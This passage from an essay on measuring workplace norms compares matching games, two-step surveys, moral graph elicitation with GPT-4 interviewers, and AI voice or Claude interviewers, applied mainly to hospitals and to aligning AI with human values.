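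Researchers cannot pay people for stating their true opinions, so the first step remains open to flattering answers. If people expect others to have given such answers, their guesses may be wrong too. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024) tested for this bias in *Measuring norms*, and Charness and colleagues report that the effect was small and not statistically significant. Aycinena and colleagues still warn researchers who study sensitive local norms about the bias, because the risk seems to grow when people know that others had a reason to misreport. Staff who think that managers will read the survey know that their colleagues have such a reason.

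### Interviews that ask which value is wiser

All these methods require someone to list the possible actions in advance, and the list may leave out what people care about most. In an interview, people can bring up something the researcher had not thought of. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed moral graph elicitation, in which the language model GPT-4 interviews people. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a talk with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

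Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent complains that a 10-year-old will not do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used in January 2021. The interviewer asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant gave a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It then wrote a card with a title and a list of things to look for, which the participant could correct. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

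To compare values, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another. In each, the new value either clarifies what really mattered about the old one or balances it with another concern. Participants read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network is the moral graph. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from values that rank high.

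The sample of 500 people matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and together they produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Women who had had or considered an abortion expressed the value "informed autonomy" most often. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method brings out expertise without anyone choosing the experts, though it is a single example.

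They also found that participants chose cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time), and they conclude that the values apply widely. Some cards may instead have been agreeable enough to suit almost any question.

The stories are a more serious weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change sound like progress. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. One could test this by showing participants an equally convincing story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If they also approved of that change, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than participants' own ideas of wisdom.

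In a hospital, the interviewer could ask a nurse about a discharge that went well and what she looked for before the patient left. She might mention whether somebody was at home to help, which a list of discharge times would not show. But the 500 participants were advising strangers and had no manager to worry about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper by the method's developers and others, proposes aligning AI systems and the organisations around them together, using richer descriptions of values than preferences or loose text. It does not test the interviews in a workplace.

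### Staff surveys and AI interviewers

Many hospitals around the world already survey their staff about patient-safety culture, using a questionnaire published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It includes questions about whether a supervisor wants staff to work faster during busy times, even if it means taking shortcuts, and how often staff report a mistake that someone caught before it reached the patient.

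Most of the items are about what happens on the unit, so in Bicchieri's terms they measure conduct more than norms. But some of the wording implies a standard. A nurse who agrees that her supervisor encourages shortcuts implies that there is a longer way to do the work, and probably that it is safer. Her answer also links the shortcuts to busy times, which the treatment records used to study intensive care did not.

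Answers also differ by rank. Sara Singer and colleagues (2008) found in *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals* that senior managers reported fewer problems than front-line workers did. A hospital average would hide this difference, and a developer who interviewed only managers would think routine practice was better than it is.

Unlike a fixed survey, an AI interviewer could ask follow-up questions. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. But employees have less reason to tell their employer which rules they break than job applicants have to talk about themselves.

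Anthropic used this approach to study work in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), where its model Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. In the general workforce sample, people described their use as 65% working together with AI and 35% handing tasks over to it. Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude had found an almost even split. The two groups of users were different, so this does not prove that people misdescribed their work. But a hospital could compare how its own staff describe their work with records of what they do, and any gap might show how they would like to work.

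### Staff whose standards come from the routine

Asking members what the norms are is unreliable if they learned what to think from the routine. Interviews with the Phoenix schedulers who had learned from others to enter false dates might only produce another description of that routine.

New staff have had less time to learn it. They bring standards from their training or their last employer, just as recruits came to the post-communist agency believing in its budget formula. They also know less about why the routine exists, so some of what they object to will turn out to be sensible.

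The matching game could help separate local habits from wider standards. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked students born inside and outside the US to rate tipping and punctuality. The students' ratings changed with the group whose answers they had to match, in line with that group's actual norms. A hospital could ask a new nurse to match her current colleagues and then her former classmates. If she rates skipping an identity check as acceptable only when matching her colleagues, she has noticed a local norm without adopting it.

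People who have left have less to fear from the managers, but employee reviews show that they may also have grievances. Retired staff can describe practice before a target or payment rule came in. They may remember the past as better than it was, so it helps to ask for particular cases and check them against dated records. A retired scheduler's claim that patients used to choose their dates is more credible if the old appointment book records their requests.

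Patients and pupils experience the results of an institution's routines and have little reason to defend them. The standard US survey of hospital patients long asked how often they got help as soon as they wanted it after pressing the call button. The patient decides what counts as soon enough in that question, unlike in the 14-day target at Phoenix. Pupils can be good judges too. In the Gates-funded *Measures of Effective Teaching* project, pupils' ratings of a teacher in one class helped predict test-score gains in her other classes. But a patient waiting for help cannot see that the nurse is with someone who has stopped breathing, and may want things that no good hospital would provide.

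A personal stake may distort people's reports of a norm less than one might expect. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), also in a paper called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, used the matching method with dividers, recipients and uninvolved people in the dictator game. All three groups reported much the same norm. So if nurses and patients disagree about a ward's norms, the reason may be that they know different things about the ward. This is a tentative guess, because people playing for a few dollars have no professional pride at stake and are not in pain.

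Interviewers can also ask members about a case without the usual pressures. An interviewer might describe a patient and ask when she should leave intensive care if every other patient already had a bed. This question removes the bed shortage, whose effects are built into the treatment records. An interviewer could ask Phoenix schedulers what date they would enter if headquarters had no target, and separately what they would enter if all their colleagues used the patient's date.

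In a similar thought experiment, Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually honest man whether he would keep telling the truth if he found out that everyone else lies. He may never have considered this, but if he says no, his honesty depends on what he expects others to do. A scheduler who would enter the patient's date as soon as her colleagues did is in the reverse position, because she already accepts the standard but doesn't yet follow it.

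Staff describing what they would do in an imaginary hospital can claim high standards without having to meet them, and those who have spent years on a full ward may find it hard to imagine any other kind. Their answers are more convincing if they match what the same staff do on quiet days, or if the staff acknowledge what they would have to give up. A nurse who says she would cancel an operation to keep a patient another night tells us more about her priorities than one who only says that patient safety is important.

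### Cost, candour and what each method recovers

| Method | Cost | Resistance to flattering answers | What it recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff survey | Low | Weak, unless staff trust that it is anonymous | What staff see happening, and some of their opinions |
| Paid matching | Moderate to high | Fairly strong, because people earn money by predicting others | The norm that members think they share |
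| Two-step method | Moderate to high, with two rounds of questions | Weak for opinions, stronger for the paid guesses | Private opinions, beliefs about others, and the gap between them |
| Moral graph interviews | About 15 minutes a person, plus computing | Untested among employees | What people look for when they choose, and which values they find wiser |

Payments that attract students will not attract professionals. Burks and Krupka paid advisers $70 just for attending, and one who matched every answer could expect about $250 in all. Researchers can save money by asking people to guess their colleagues' opinions without paying them, but Görges and Nosenzo warn that respondents may then report their own opinion because it takes less effort, or describe their own conduct as more acceptable than they know others find it.

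Görges and Nosenzo prefer the paid methods when researchers can afford them, and the two-step method when nobody is sure that a clear norm exists. Such uncertainty is likely in an institution that has stopped practising its ideal.

Interviews that ask for detail can discourage candour. Moral graph elicitation asks for particular episodes, and on a ward with 20 nurses an episode can identify the person who describes it. Nurses might tell an interviewer run by the hospital about the identity checks they skip, but only if they believe their manager won't find out.
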